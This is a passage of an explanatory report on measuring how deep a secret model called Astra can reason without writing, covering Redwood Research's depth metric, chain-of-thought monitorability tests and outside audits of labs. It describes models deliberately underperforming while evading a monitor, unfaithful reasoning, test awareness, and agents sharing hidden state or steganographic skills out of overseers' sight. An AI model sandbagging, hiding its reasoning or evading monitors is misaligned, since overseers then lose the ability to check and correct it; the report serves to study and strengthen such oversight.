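Pachocki's use of a ratio was sensible in one respect, because much of the disagreement about gates cancels out if the same person measures both models in the same way. Redwood Research therefore recommends reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, and publishing the method. Pachocki's reference model, GPT-4, is not open. Using different methods for the two models would also distort the ratio. On Gemma 3 1B, the automatic calculator's figure is 2.9 times Redwood's, so a developer could make its own model look almost three times shallower by using the calculator for the reference model and Redwood's method for its own.

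Whether the count covers one token or a whole answer matters even more. A transformer keeps a cache of what each layer computed for earlier tokens, and each layer normally reads only its own entries. Geiping and colleagues also proposed a memory-saving version of their looped model in which different runs of the loop share space in the cache. An early run at one token can then read what a late run stored at the previous token, so the computation can continue from token to token without going through the text.

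In the invented model with four runs, such a path could grow by about 60 layers, or 5,160 operations, with every token. After 1,000 tokens it would be more than five million operations long, but a count for a single token would still be 10,320. Redwood Research did not discuss this design in September, but classed it as very deep in its November version. OpenAI has not said how Astra's cache works. On a public test of long calculations done without written reasoning, Astra handled chains roughly three to four times as long as OpenAI's next best model could. A shared cache could explain that result, but the result doesn't prove there is one, and the denials by OpenAI's staff are evidence against it. Still, a figure for "the depth of the computation graph" could be accurate for each token but too low by a factor of 500 for a thousand-token answer.

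How much a doubling matters depends on how fast depth would have grown anyway. Redwood found that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. Under a common rule for efficient training, that number should grow with the square root of training compute, so depth should grow with the eighth root. Training compute for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. The eighth root of 5 is about 1.22, so depth would grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

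About three and a half years passed between the releases of GPT-4 and Astra, so a doubling in depth would almost exactly match the projected trend. This makes the top of Pachocki's range look less dramatic. But the depth of open models has hardly grown since GPT-4, with Kimi K3 a very recent exception. Redwood thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is weak evidence for Redwood's view. The formula gives it a depth of about 3,000, roughly a third of GPT-3's, though it is presumably much smaller than Astra.

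### Where the measure goes wrong

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has at least one and a half times the NLS depth of GPT-4, even though it has only about two-thirds as many layers (61, compared with an assumed 96 for GPT-4). Its NLS depth is so high because each layer twice runs the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 operations to the path, for a total of 12,200 across the model.

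Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition. The rescaling works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it clearly can't do dangerous reasoning. Redwood argues that a company could justify leaving out such a step by disclosing only how much arithmetic and how many learned parameters it involves. Redwood also considered larger gates, which could perform the whole algorithm in one step but would require other changes to the definition.

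This seems right about the rescaling, but it explains only part of the anomaly. Without those operations, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter, so the depth is still at least 9,150. The formula gives about 5,400 for a standard model with 61 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of about a million tokens. Exceptions would also be harder to judge for a secret model, because outsiders would have to trust the developer's description of the step it wanted to leave out.

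Kimi K3 is a harder case because its extra depth may matter. Many of its layers update a running summary of earlier tokens with each new one, instead of looking back at all of them. Counting these updates one after another would make the depth grow with the length of the text, but a mathematically equivalent calculation does much of the computation in parallel, so Kimi K3's NLS depth is only moderately higher than a standard transformer's. Redwood finds this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if Kimi K3 had reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

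Looping raises a similar doubt, since NLS depth counts a repeated layer the same as a new one. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that explained Astra's design for general readers, argues that a repeated layer helps less because it adds no new knowledge, just as extra time helps a mathematician less than extra ability. When the blog asked Anthropic's model Fable to estimate the difference, Fable estimated that doubling the layers by looping gains 0.03 of a model generation, while adding real layers gains about 0.25. These figures are only an AI's guess, but it is plausible that repeated layers help less. Redwood still expects NLS depth to be a decent guide to how worrying a looped model is.

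Redwood's main reply to all these cases is that the errors are small compared with the changes it most wants to detect. Overestimating depth by a factor of two or three wouldn't hide a switch to latent reasoning, which could multiply depth by 1,000. This is a good defence of NLS depth as a way to detect radical new designs, but it is less helpful with Astra, where the whole dispute is about a factor of two or three. Redwood suggests that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of arithmetic along it.

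#### Communication between agents

NLS depth can also understate hidden computation, because a group of AI agents can share a great deal of hidden thinking without making the longest path much longer. Suppose one agent reads part of another's cache, with each layer reading only from the matching layer. Information still moves only upwards through the layers, so the depth barely changes, even though the agents are sharing information without writing any text to each other. A similar problem arises if developers have already built very deep models that communicate in text, and then let them exchange internal numbers instead. Thousands of agents might begin to work as one opaque system, but if they work in parallel, the longest path need not grow much.

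Redwood Research acknowledges the gap and proposes a second measure, the total arithmetic done by any group of models that interact without readable text. This total would jump if many agents began to share internal numbers. It would also rise steadily as ordinary models grew, so it is useful mainly for spotting very large jumps. Redwood Research also wants companies to describe how their agents communicate, including whether they share caches or store memories as internal numbers.

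#### Text that people can no longer follow

NLS depth limits how many steps in a row a model could hide, but it doesn't measure how much of that capacity the model uses. It stays the same if a developer trains a model to skip written steps and do more of the work within each forward pass. It also stays the same if the chain of thought becomes gibberish during training, because the tokens still count as readable if the model originally learned them from human material.

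This is a serious limitation in Astra's case. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model more often produced "empty or nearly empty" chains of thought. When that happens, a monitor has little or nothing to read, even if an outsider has confirmed the model's exact depth.

Redwood Research deliberately made NLS depth insensitive to these changes. Nobody can tell before training how legible a model's reasoning will be, and Redwood wanted a figure that could inform the decision whether to train the model. It also suspects that keeping the text readable will be technically easier if depth stays low. A rule requiring clean English would give developers a reason to train the chain of thought to look good, which could make it less honest.

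NLS depth can also miss skills that a model learns by training on another model's output. A shallow model could learn from a very deep one how to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, a skill it might never have developed alone, and its NLS depth would still be low. Redwood therefore suggests that companies disclose when they train models on the output of very deep ones.

Paraphrasing could reveal some hidden computation that measuring depth would miss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest rewording a model's reasoning while keeping its meaning, then checking whether the model still performs as well. If it does worse, it may have been relying on something in the text that people can't see, although unfamiliar wording can also hurt performance. In a related experiment that Redwood cites from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, training a base model on paraphrased reasoning worked about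 as well as training it on the original text. Paraphrasing tests need an existing model, as do tests of what a model can solve without writing any reasoning.

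## What can tests of the finished model reveal about its design?

Anyone who can send Astra questions can test it, whatever OpenAI keeps secret. This is called black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. If a model immediately gives the right answer to a question that takes at least 50 steps in sequence, its design must allow at least 50 steps, unless it had memorized the answer or found a shortcut. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the design may be too shallow, or the model may never have learned the method or may not have used its full ability. Tests can therefore show that a model's design allows more sequential steps than its developer admits, but they can't rule this out.

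Even catching a false claim would require a very hard question. One public test asks a model to follow a chain of lookups, in which each answer tells it where to look next. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra followed ten links without an error. Ten steps is far fewer than the 48 to 192 layers that Pachocki's claim might allow, so the result doesn't suggest that OpenAI understated anything.

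### Solving problems without writing

In the main test of latent computation, a model answers difficult questions without any chain of thought, and testers compare its results with the time people need for the same questions. They usually report a 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 30-minute horizon, for example, can immediately answer about half of the questions that would take a skilled person half an hour.

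The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran this test on Astra with problems from mathematics competitions. In the system card, OpenAI reported a result of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, which could have inflated its figure by letting it remember answers instead of working them out. AISI also had little time for the tests.

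*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a broader test that outsiders ran through the public interface four days after the release. They used 37 benchmarks from an earlier study, Think Fast, covering mathematics, puzzles, programming and several other subjects. They estimated that Astra's horizon was between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This agrees with AISI's result, but the estimate is less reliable than it looks.

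The difficulty was that Astra had outgrown the tests. It scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and few of the others contained long tasks. The testers' results fit a curve of the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, *h* was 150 minutes and *k* was only 0.28. A curve that flat predicts that Astra would still solve about 35% of tasks ten times longer than its horizon, yet would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person one minute.

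The testers found this implausible. They added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This doubled *k* to 0.55 and cut the horizon to 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's results barely varied, the horizon fell to nine minutes. When a reader asked what evidence supported the imaginary failures, the testers replied that Astra already failed many much shorter puzzles, and that including a single benchmark of 32-hour tasks would have lowered their median estimate from 7.2 hours to 1.6. The assumption seems reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on tests nobody has run.

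The horizon also varies widely by subject. Astra's was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics, close to AISI's figure, but 90 seconds on sudoku and 15 seconds on KenKen, another number puzzle. The median across the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable figure was two to three minutes. "Thirty minutes" therefore fairly describes Astra's mathematics, but not everything it does without writing.

Raw scores are better evidence that something changed. The Think Fast study had estimated a horizon of three minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, which covers the whole range for Astra. But Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its scores were an average of 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37. Astra scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a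 test of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 1%. Contamination is unlikely to explain improvements this broad. The comparison isn't exact, because the testers gave Astra different instructions and took one answer per question instead of eight.

Astra also arrived earlier than forecast. Think Fast, using data up to April 2026, had predicted that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

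Nobody knows how to convert these minutes into layers. If Pachocki's "factor of two" also covered Sol, Astra can be at most four times as deep as Sol, which would require Sol to have half GPT-4's depth and Astra to have double. AISI's horizon rose more than eightfold. This is consistent with Pachocki's claim, because a little more depth might bring many more problems within reach, and better training might do the same without extra depth.

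### What Astra still writes down

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, so OpenAI also measures controllability. This is the share of attempts in which a model follows an instruction about its reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters, while it works on a problem. The full test has over 13,000 tasks, and OpenAI reported results for the three question-and-answer sets. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared reasoning texts of similar length. For those between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of attempts, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%.

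AISI ran its own version of the test and got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. These levels aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, but both tests show a large increase. The increase came quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described the company's view that the low scores were good news for safety.

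Controllability measures whether a model can control its reasoning when instructed to, not whether it would do so unprompted, and it is only loosely linked to successful evasion. In some tests in a November study by OpenAI, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In the system card, however, Astra had both much more control than Sol and more success against monitors that read only the chain of thought.

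OpenAI traced most of Astra's lower monitorability to shorter chains of thought that left out what a monitor needed. In three groups of tests, the gap between Astra and Sol mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. Astra stayed harder to monitor in two others, on destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to the health questions, but its reasoning justified them on what looked like independent grounds. Less faithful reasoning therefore seems to explain a smaller part of the drop in monitorability.

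One experiment gives fairly direct evidence that Astra's latent computation still has a limit. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that normally take Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to solve them secretly during unrelated programming work. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always noticed. Astra evidently needs to write out its reasoning for problems that hard.

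*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that the monitor knew to look for irrelevant mathematics, and that mathematics is unusually hard to do without writing out the steps. It also points out that a harmful task could require written reasoning, none of which need look harmful. These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as proof that monitoring works, but they matter less for the narrower question of depth, because Astra did not solve the problems without written reasoning, whatever the monitor knew.

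### Capability or architecture?

Korbak blamed the fall in monitorability on greater capability rather than Astra's loops, and also pointed out that controllability had risen over several generations of models, together with the ability to solve problems without writing.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* estimates that capability gains alone should have raised AISI's horizon to only five to nine minutes, and calls the unexplained remainder "dark matter". The estimate is one commentator's extrapolation from a chart of OpenAI's models alone, and contamination could account for part of the gap. But a result three to six times higher than expected still needs explaining, and Korbak's correlation doesn't explain it. If looping improved Astra's silent reasoning, and that improved its control over its text, the two abilities would rise together as he described.

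On 10 November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied models from GPT-5 to Astra and examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. It used controllability and no-CoT capability, the ability to reason without a written chain of thought, as proxies for monitorability. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved no-CoT reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues called both proxies imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

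This is consistent with OpenAI's statement in September that architecture didn't explain the change in controllability. It is harder to reconcile with Korbak's broader claim that architecture didn't cause the fall in monitorability, because no-CoT capability is one of the two proxies for monitorability. Korbak could still be right if architecture had only a small effect in Astra's case. But the critics were right that architecture was a possible cause.

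The study measured pretraining by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text before any later training. To calculate it, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing at random among eight options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The link with silent reasoning makes sense because predicting the next token of a calculation or an argument often requires working something out within one forward pass.

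draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for this link and called on all frontier labs to publish how their models' perplexities relate to their no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI had. If they did, outsiders could look for models that reason silently much better than their perplexity predicts. A large excess would suggest that something other than better pretraining was at work, possibly a deeper architecture.

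That would be useful, but it could easily miss a loop. If looping helps a model predict text, its perplexity falls too, and the comparison makes the improvement look like an effect of pretraining. To separate the two effects, outsiders would have to compare similar models with and without loops, which they can't do for a design they haven't seen.

### Different designs with similar scores

Suppose one lab builds a model with 120 separate layers, and another builds one that runs 60 layers twice. Both models have a depth of 10,320 if they share the width and context length of the invented model discussed earlier. The first has about twice as many parameters in its layers, so it can probably store more information. But the second lab can make up for that with wider layers, more experts or better training data, and the two models could have similar scores on every test.

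But only the second lab could try running its 60 layers 20 times, for a depth of 103,200. Greenblatt worried about this possibility with Astra, and no test at the present setting would reveal it.

A tester might hope to recognise a looped model by what it is good at, since small experiments suggest that looping helps with multi-step problems much more than with memory. Astra's improvements over GPT-5.5 partly fit this pattern:

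| Test without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% | +64 |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% | +56 |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% | +37 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% | +25 |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | +12 |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | +10 |
| A-level multiple choice | 81% | 89% | +8 |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | +6 |

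Astra improved most on tasks that require several steps, and much less on crosswords and school examinations, which depend more on knowledge. But sudoku also takes many steps, and Astra barely improved on it. GPT-5.5 had already scored 81% on the A-level questions, which left little room for improvement. Extra training on puzzles could also produce much the same pattern in a model without loops. Since OpenAI has trained models on reasoning problems, I wouldn't treat the table as even suggestive evidence of loops.

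One design can also produce different scores. When the outside testers added a meaningless count from 1 to 500 to each competition problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 points from 77%. In an ordinary transformer, the extra tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel but hardly lengthen its longest sequence of steps. In a looped model whose runs share a cache, they could lengthen that sequence too. The improvement fits either design, and it shows that a no-CoT score depends on more than depth.

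Misleading reasoning isn't a reliable sign of looping either. In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions, then checked whether the models mentioned the hints that changed their answers. DeepSeek R1 mentioned them only 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). R1, whose design is public, runs each of its layers once.

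### Speed, price and hidden size

Speed is the only outside evidence that could, in principle, set an upper limit on a model's depth, because layers must run one after another. Suppose the fastest available hardware needs 50 microseconds per layer. A model that produces a token every 10 milliseconds can then run at most 200 layers in sequence per token. A model that ran 100,000 layers in sequence would take five seconds per token, which users would notice.

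In practice, the ceiling is loose because developers often have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. If the large model accepts four tokens per pass, a token every 10 milliseconds is compatible with a pass of 40 milliseconds, or 800 layers. OpenAI also hides Astra's chain of thought, so a long pause before an answer could mean either written or latent reasoning. Timing one-token answers would avoid most of this ambiguity, but network delays and busy servers would still add noise to the measurements. A tester would also have to guess what hardware OpenAI uses.

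The speed of a whole task is much less informative. In simulated computer work, according to OpenAI, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, and Astra scored higher. That doesn't show that Astra is shallower, because Astra also tends to write less. A model that takes twice as long per token but writes a third as many tokens finishes in two-thirds of the time. Price is even weaker evidence. Looping raises costs by adding arithmetic but lowers them by saving memory, and a developer can set prices for purely commercial reasons.

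Outsiders have extracted an exact architectural figure from secret models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the hidden size of several OpenAI models through the public interface. A language model's last step takes a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the hidden size, and multiplies it by a fixed table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same *d* basic lists, so a tester who collects enough lists can find *d* by counting how many are independent. The hidden size was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, two older models, and the queries cost less than $20.

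OpenAI and Google then restricted the interface features that had made this possible. Even with those features, the method would not reveal a model's depth, because the last step exposes the width of the list it receives but not the number of layers that produced it. Knowing the width helps only slightly with Redwood's formula, in which doubling the width adds four operations per layer, or about 5% in the invented model.

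Ordinary use reveals even less. Raschka gave his impressions of Astra after trying it and was still writing about "architecture rumors".

### What outsiders can't test

OpenAI doesn't offer the public a mode in which Astra never reasons before answering. The outside testers instead chose low reasoning effort and told Astra to answer immediately, and they recorded no hidden reasoning tokens. But OpenAI hides the reasoning itself, so the testers had to rely on OpenAI's count of those tokens.

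Some set-ups keep information that testers can't read. ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that uses unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in another that preserved "opaque reasoning state" between requests. This state may be reasoning text that OpenAI keeps hidden, but testers who can't read it can't rule out saved internal numbers, which would let a latent computation continue from one request to the next.

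AISI had better access than the public and could read Astra's raw reasoning. It found the text compressed but generally understandable, with more phrases of unclear meaning than in earlier models. Despite its access, AISI couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and it made no claim about how well the model could be monitored overall. The public interface also left out up to 80% of the reasoning summaries on long simulated cyberattacks, which would limit anyone relying on them to monitor the model.

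As a condition of access in later work, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. According to Exame, AISI complained that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. In one simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor, checked records in which Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't say how many records the comparison covered or why the extra text made the monitor worse. AISI warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, which are harder to check for when evaluators can use only one company's models.

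#### A model that doesn't try

A low no-CoT score is reassuring only if the model was not deliberately underperforming. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

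Astra was following instructions in that experiment, and nobody has shown that it held back on the tests of silent reasoning. Its high scores on those tests suggest it didn't hold back much. The problem is more serious for a future model that scores low, because a tester would have to decide whether it lacked the ability or concealed it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on well-known tests without changing its depth.

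Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. Exame describes a November study in which OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. The models wrote this in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real programming sessions it examined. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

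#### Models and settings out of reach

Black-box tests provide evidence only about the model being tested. OpenAI's staff were using Astra before its release, when the public couldn't test it. Results for Astra also couldn't establish the depth of GPT-6.2 Astra when that model arrived in November. If Astra's number of loops is adjustable, people testing the public interface can't tell which setting OpenAI's researchers use.

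## What could a lab disclose, and what could an outside reviewer confirm?

Public testers can't reach a lab's unreleased models or internal settings. A lab that wants outsiders to believe its limit on latent computation therefore has to publish a figure or give a reviewer access. Redwood Research proposed combining the two on 10 September 2026, about a week after Pachocki's post.

### A ratio instead of a design

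Redwood wants AI companies to regularly report the depth of their near-frontier models as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, and wants an outside evaluator to verify the figures. Each company would publish its method. If it found a mathematical rearrangement that made its own model look shallower, it would have to apply the same rearrangement to the open model.

The report would cover the models the company's staff use most and the deepest near-frontier model in more than trivial use. A company might report, for instance, that its main model is 3.5 times as deep as gpt-oss-120b and that one research prototype is 19 times as deep. Readers would learn that the company was experimenting with something very different from its main model, but not how many layers either model stores.

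Redwood's suggested interval of about six months between reports may be too long. OpenAI released Astra in September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so a lab could develop and release a new flagship model before the next report. The extra reviews that Redwood suggests for significantly deeper models would help, but the lab would have to notice the change and call the reviewers.

Redwood also asks companies to disclose roughly what share of their research computing and researchers they devote to designs that could allow much more latent reasoning. These figures would give outsiders some warning before such models appear, since a company with only shallow models today could have a third of its researchers trying to replace written reasoning.

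A company that doesn't want to discuss depth could report on capabilities instead. Redwood suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The company would calculate one index for overall ability and another for ability without written reasoning, then estimate how much a new design or training method raises each. Suppose a gain of 10 points overall has usually come with a gain of 8 points without written reasoning. A method that raised the overall index by 10 points and the index without written reasoning by 20 would be worrying, whatever the model's architecture.

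Such testing would catch a model that had learned to skip written steps without getting deeper, a change that a depth figure would miss. Redwood also proposes that the company fine-tune models on similar tasks before testing them, which should make it harder for a model to hide its ability. But the company would choose the tests, so a reviewer would have to check the choice of tests as well as the scores.

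### What secrecy protects

Labs keep their designs secret because of concerns about competition, copying and security. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's architecture, and Achiam argued that publishing methods helps other developers catch up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave similar reasons in November for withholding a different kind of research data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called it commercially sensitive and said publishing it could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

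Publishing only a ratio would give competitors little help in copying a model. A competitor who knew the model's total depth couldn't tell how many layers it stores or repeats, and would still have to work out how to train it. A ratio wouldn't help someone steal the model's weights either. Security is a much stronger argument against giving reviewers access, because each reviewer is another person an attacker could target.

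Competition is a harder objection to dismiss. If a leading lab announced that its best model was 20 times as deep as the previous one, its rivals would learn that very deep models work and might rush to build their own. Pachocki worried that confused reporting could start such a race, but accurate reporting could start one too. A lab therefore has its best argument for secrecy when its ratio is high, which is also when the public most needs to know. A lab with a low ratio reveals very little by publishing it, so outsiders could reasonably be suspicious if it refused.

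Current practice is far from Redwood's proposal. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero for information about the model itself, a category that includes size and architecture. IBM scored 95 overall, so a commercial developer can be open about most things, but IBM isn't competing to build the world's most capable model.

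Voluntary disclosure also seems to be declining. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had also changed the indicators and made some stricter. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, compared with 74% a year earlier. The 2025 index predates Astra, but it was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it in October. OpenAI's system card for Astra continued the pattern by giving no layer or loop count.

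### From interviews to training records

Outsiders can trust a published ratio only as much as they trust whoever checked it. Redwood thinks a reviewer might be able to verify the figures without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report privately if the company's account is false. Presumably the company's engineers would do the calculation, and the reviewer would question enough of them to be confident in the result.

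#### Interviews

Interviews are most likely to expose a lie when many people know the truth. Suppose 50 engineers know that a model reasons in latent steps, and each has a 5% chance of telling the reviewer. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If only five people know about a secret prototype, the chance is about 23%. These figures are only illustrative, because the 5% is invented and colleagues influence one another. But a reviewer who relies on interviews will find it easier to confirm the basic design of a lab's main product than to discover an obscure experiment.

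The Astra leak suggests that some employees will talk. One anonymous account in the press caused alarm, and outsiders had no way to check it. A reviewer who heard the same account could have asked OpenAI for the number of loops. Employees will report privately only if they trust the reviewer and don't expect to lose their jobs, which depends partly on whistleblower law.

Interviews are much worse at catching honest mistakes. An engineer might give the depth of one forward pass when the claim is about a whole answer, or quote the default number of loops without knowing that another team has raised it. Written assurances have the same weakness. One example is OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, covered in the *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents.

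#### Documents

A reviewer with access to internal documents can compare what a company tells its own staff with what it tells the public. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in this way. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In a later review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer, something an interviewer would probably never have noticed.

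METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the pace of its AI research, along with other internal data. It concluded that the public version understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reviewer with a lab's design documents could similarly notice that the statement "within a factor of two" left out a much deeper prototype.

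But documents can be out of date, and a company can choose which ones to share. METR acknowledged after its 2025 review that its practices would not have held up against a developer trying to game them.

#### Configuration files and code

A configuration file lists the settings software uses to build a model, such as the number of layers and how many times a loop runs. With this file and the code that reads it, a reviewer could calculate the model's depth instead of relying on the company's engineers. This would catch an arithmetic error, an understated layer count, or a typical figure that the company had presented as a maximum. The reviewer needs the code because an operator may be able to override the file, for example by starting a model with 31 loops when the file specifies four.

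The code would also show whether different runs of a loop share space in the cache, a detail an engineer might not think to mention in an interview. But the reviewer can't tell from the files alone whether they belong to the model the lab runs, and a dishonest lab could show a file for a shallower model.

#### Weights

A reviewer who can inspect and run the trained weights on the lab's own machines can make that trick much harder. The weight tables show the model's width and how many layers it stores, so the reviewer would notice if a file listed 60 layers for a model that stores 90. The tables don't show whether the model runs any layer more than once, so the reviewer would also run the model and count how many times each layer executes per token.

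The reviewer could then send the same prompts to this copy and to the model customers use and compare the probabilities each assigns to the next token. If the customers' model ran its loop more often, its probabilities would almost certainly differ. Small differences between computers would complicate the comparison, but using hundreds of prompts should make a substitution hard to hide.

With access to the weights, a reviewer could also answer Greenblatt's question about the "dial" by raising the number of runs and seeing whether the model improves. Nobody can learn this from a configuration file. But a reviewer who has one model's weights learns nothing about a second model that the lab never mentions.

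Redwood wants reviewers to use this kind of access to test monitoring too. In one proposed test, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task while a monitor reads its reasoning. The testers first tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. A lab would share the unredacted results of its own tests, and the reviewer would run more. This seems useful, because a model with low depth may still write reasoning that doesn't reveal what it is doing.

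#### Training records

Training records are the best evidence of whether a lab has disclosed all its relevant models. They list the runs that used large amounts of computing power, so a reviewer can look for any run that doesn't correspond to a model on the lab's list. A reviewer also needs the records to apply Redwood's definition of readable text, which depends on how the tokens got their meaning during training. The reviewer couldn't be sure of that from the finished model alone.

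If OpenAI has compared similar models with and without loops, the records would include the results, which a reviewer could use to assess Korbak's claim that architecture did not cause Astra's fall in monitorability. But a lab could omit a run from the records it shares, and even if the records are complete, the lab could build a deeper model soon afterward.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

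The closest precedent for such a review is METR's study of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic provided test scores for internal models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Two Anthropic researchers also met METR frequently.

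METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

The study is a good precedent for including unreleased models in a review. METR saw results for three recent ones, which it knew only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic used different codenames internally. A lab can therefore include secret models in a review without revealing their internal codenames. But substitute names make it harder for a reviewer to compare the lab's list with what employees say and notice that a model is missing.

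METR's experience gives less support to Redwood's idea that interviews could be enough. METR investigated whether anything would soon slow Anthropic down, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. If it had stopped after the first conversations, it might have published something quite different. Depth is a much simpler question, but a reviewer might still discover complications late, such as shared caches.

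The interviews also excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. Many labs would consider architecture their most sensitive topic. METR's published summary of its access doesn't mention layer counts, loops or any other architectural details, so the study is not a precedent for confirming a lab's claim about its model's depth.

Publication was the least satisfactory part. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still say how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off.

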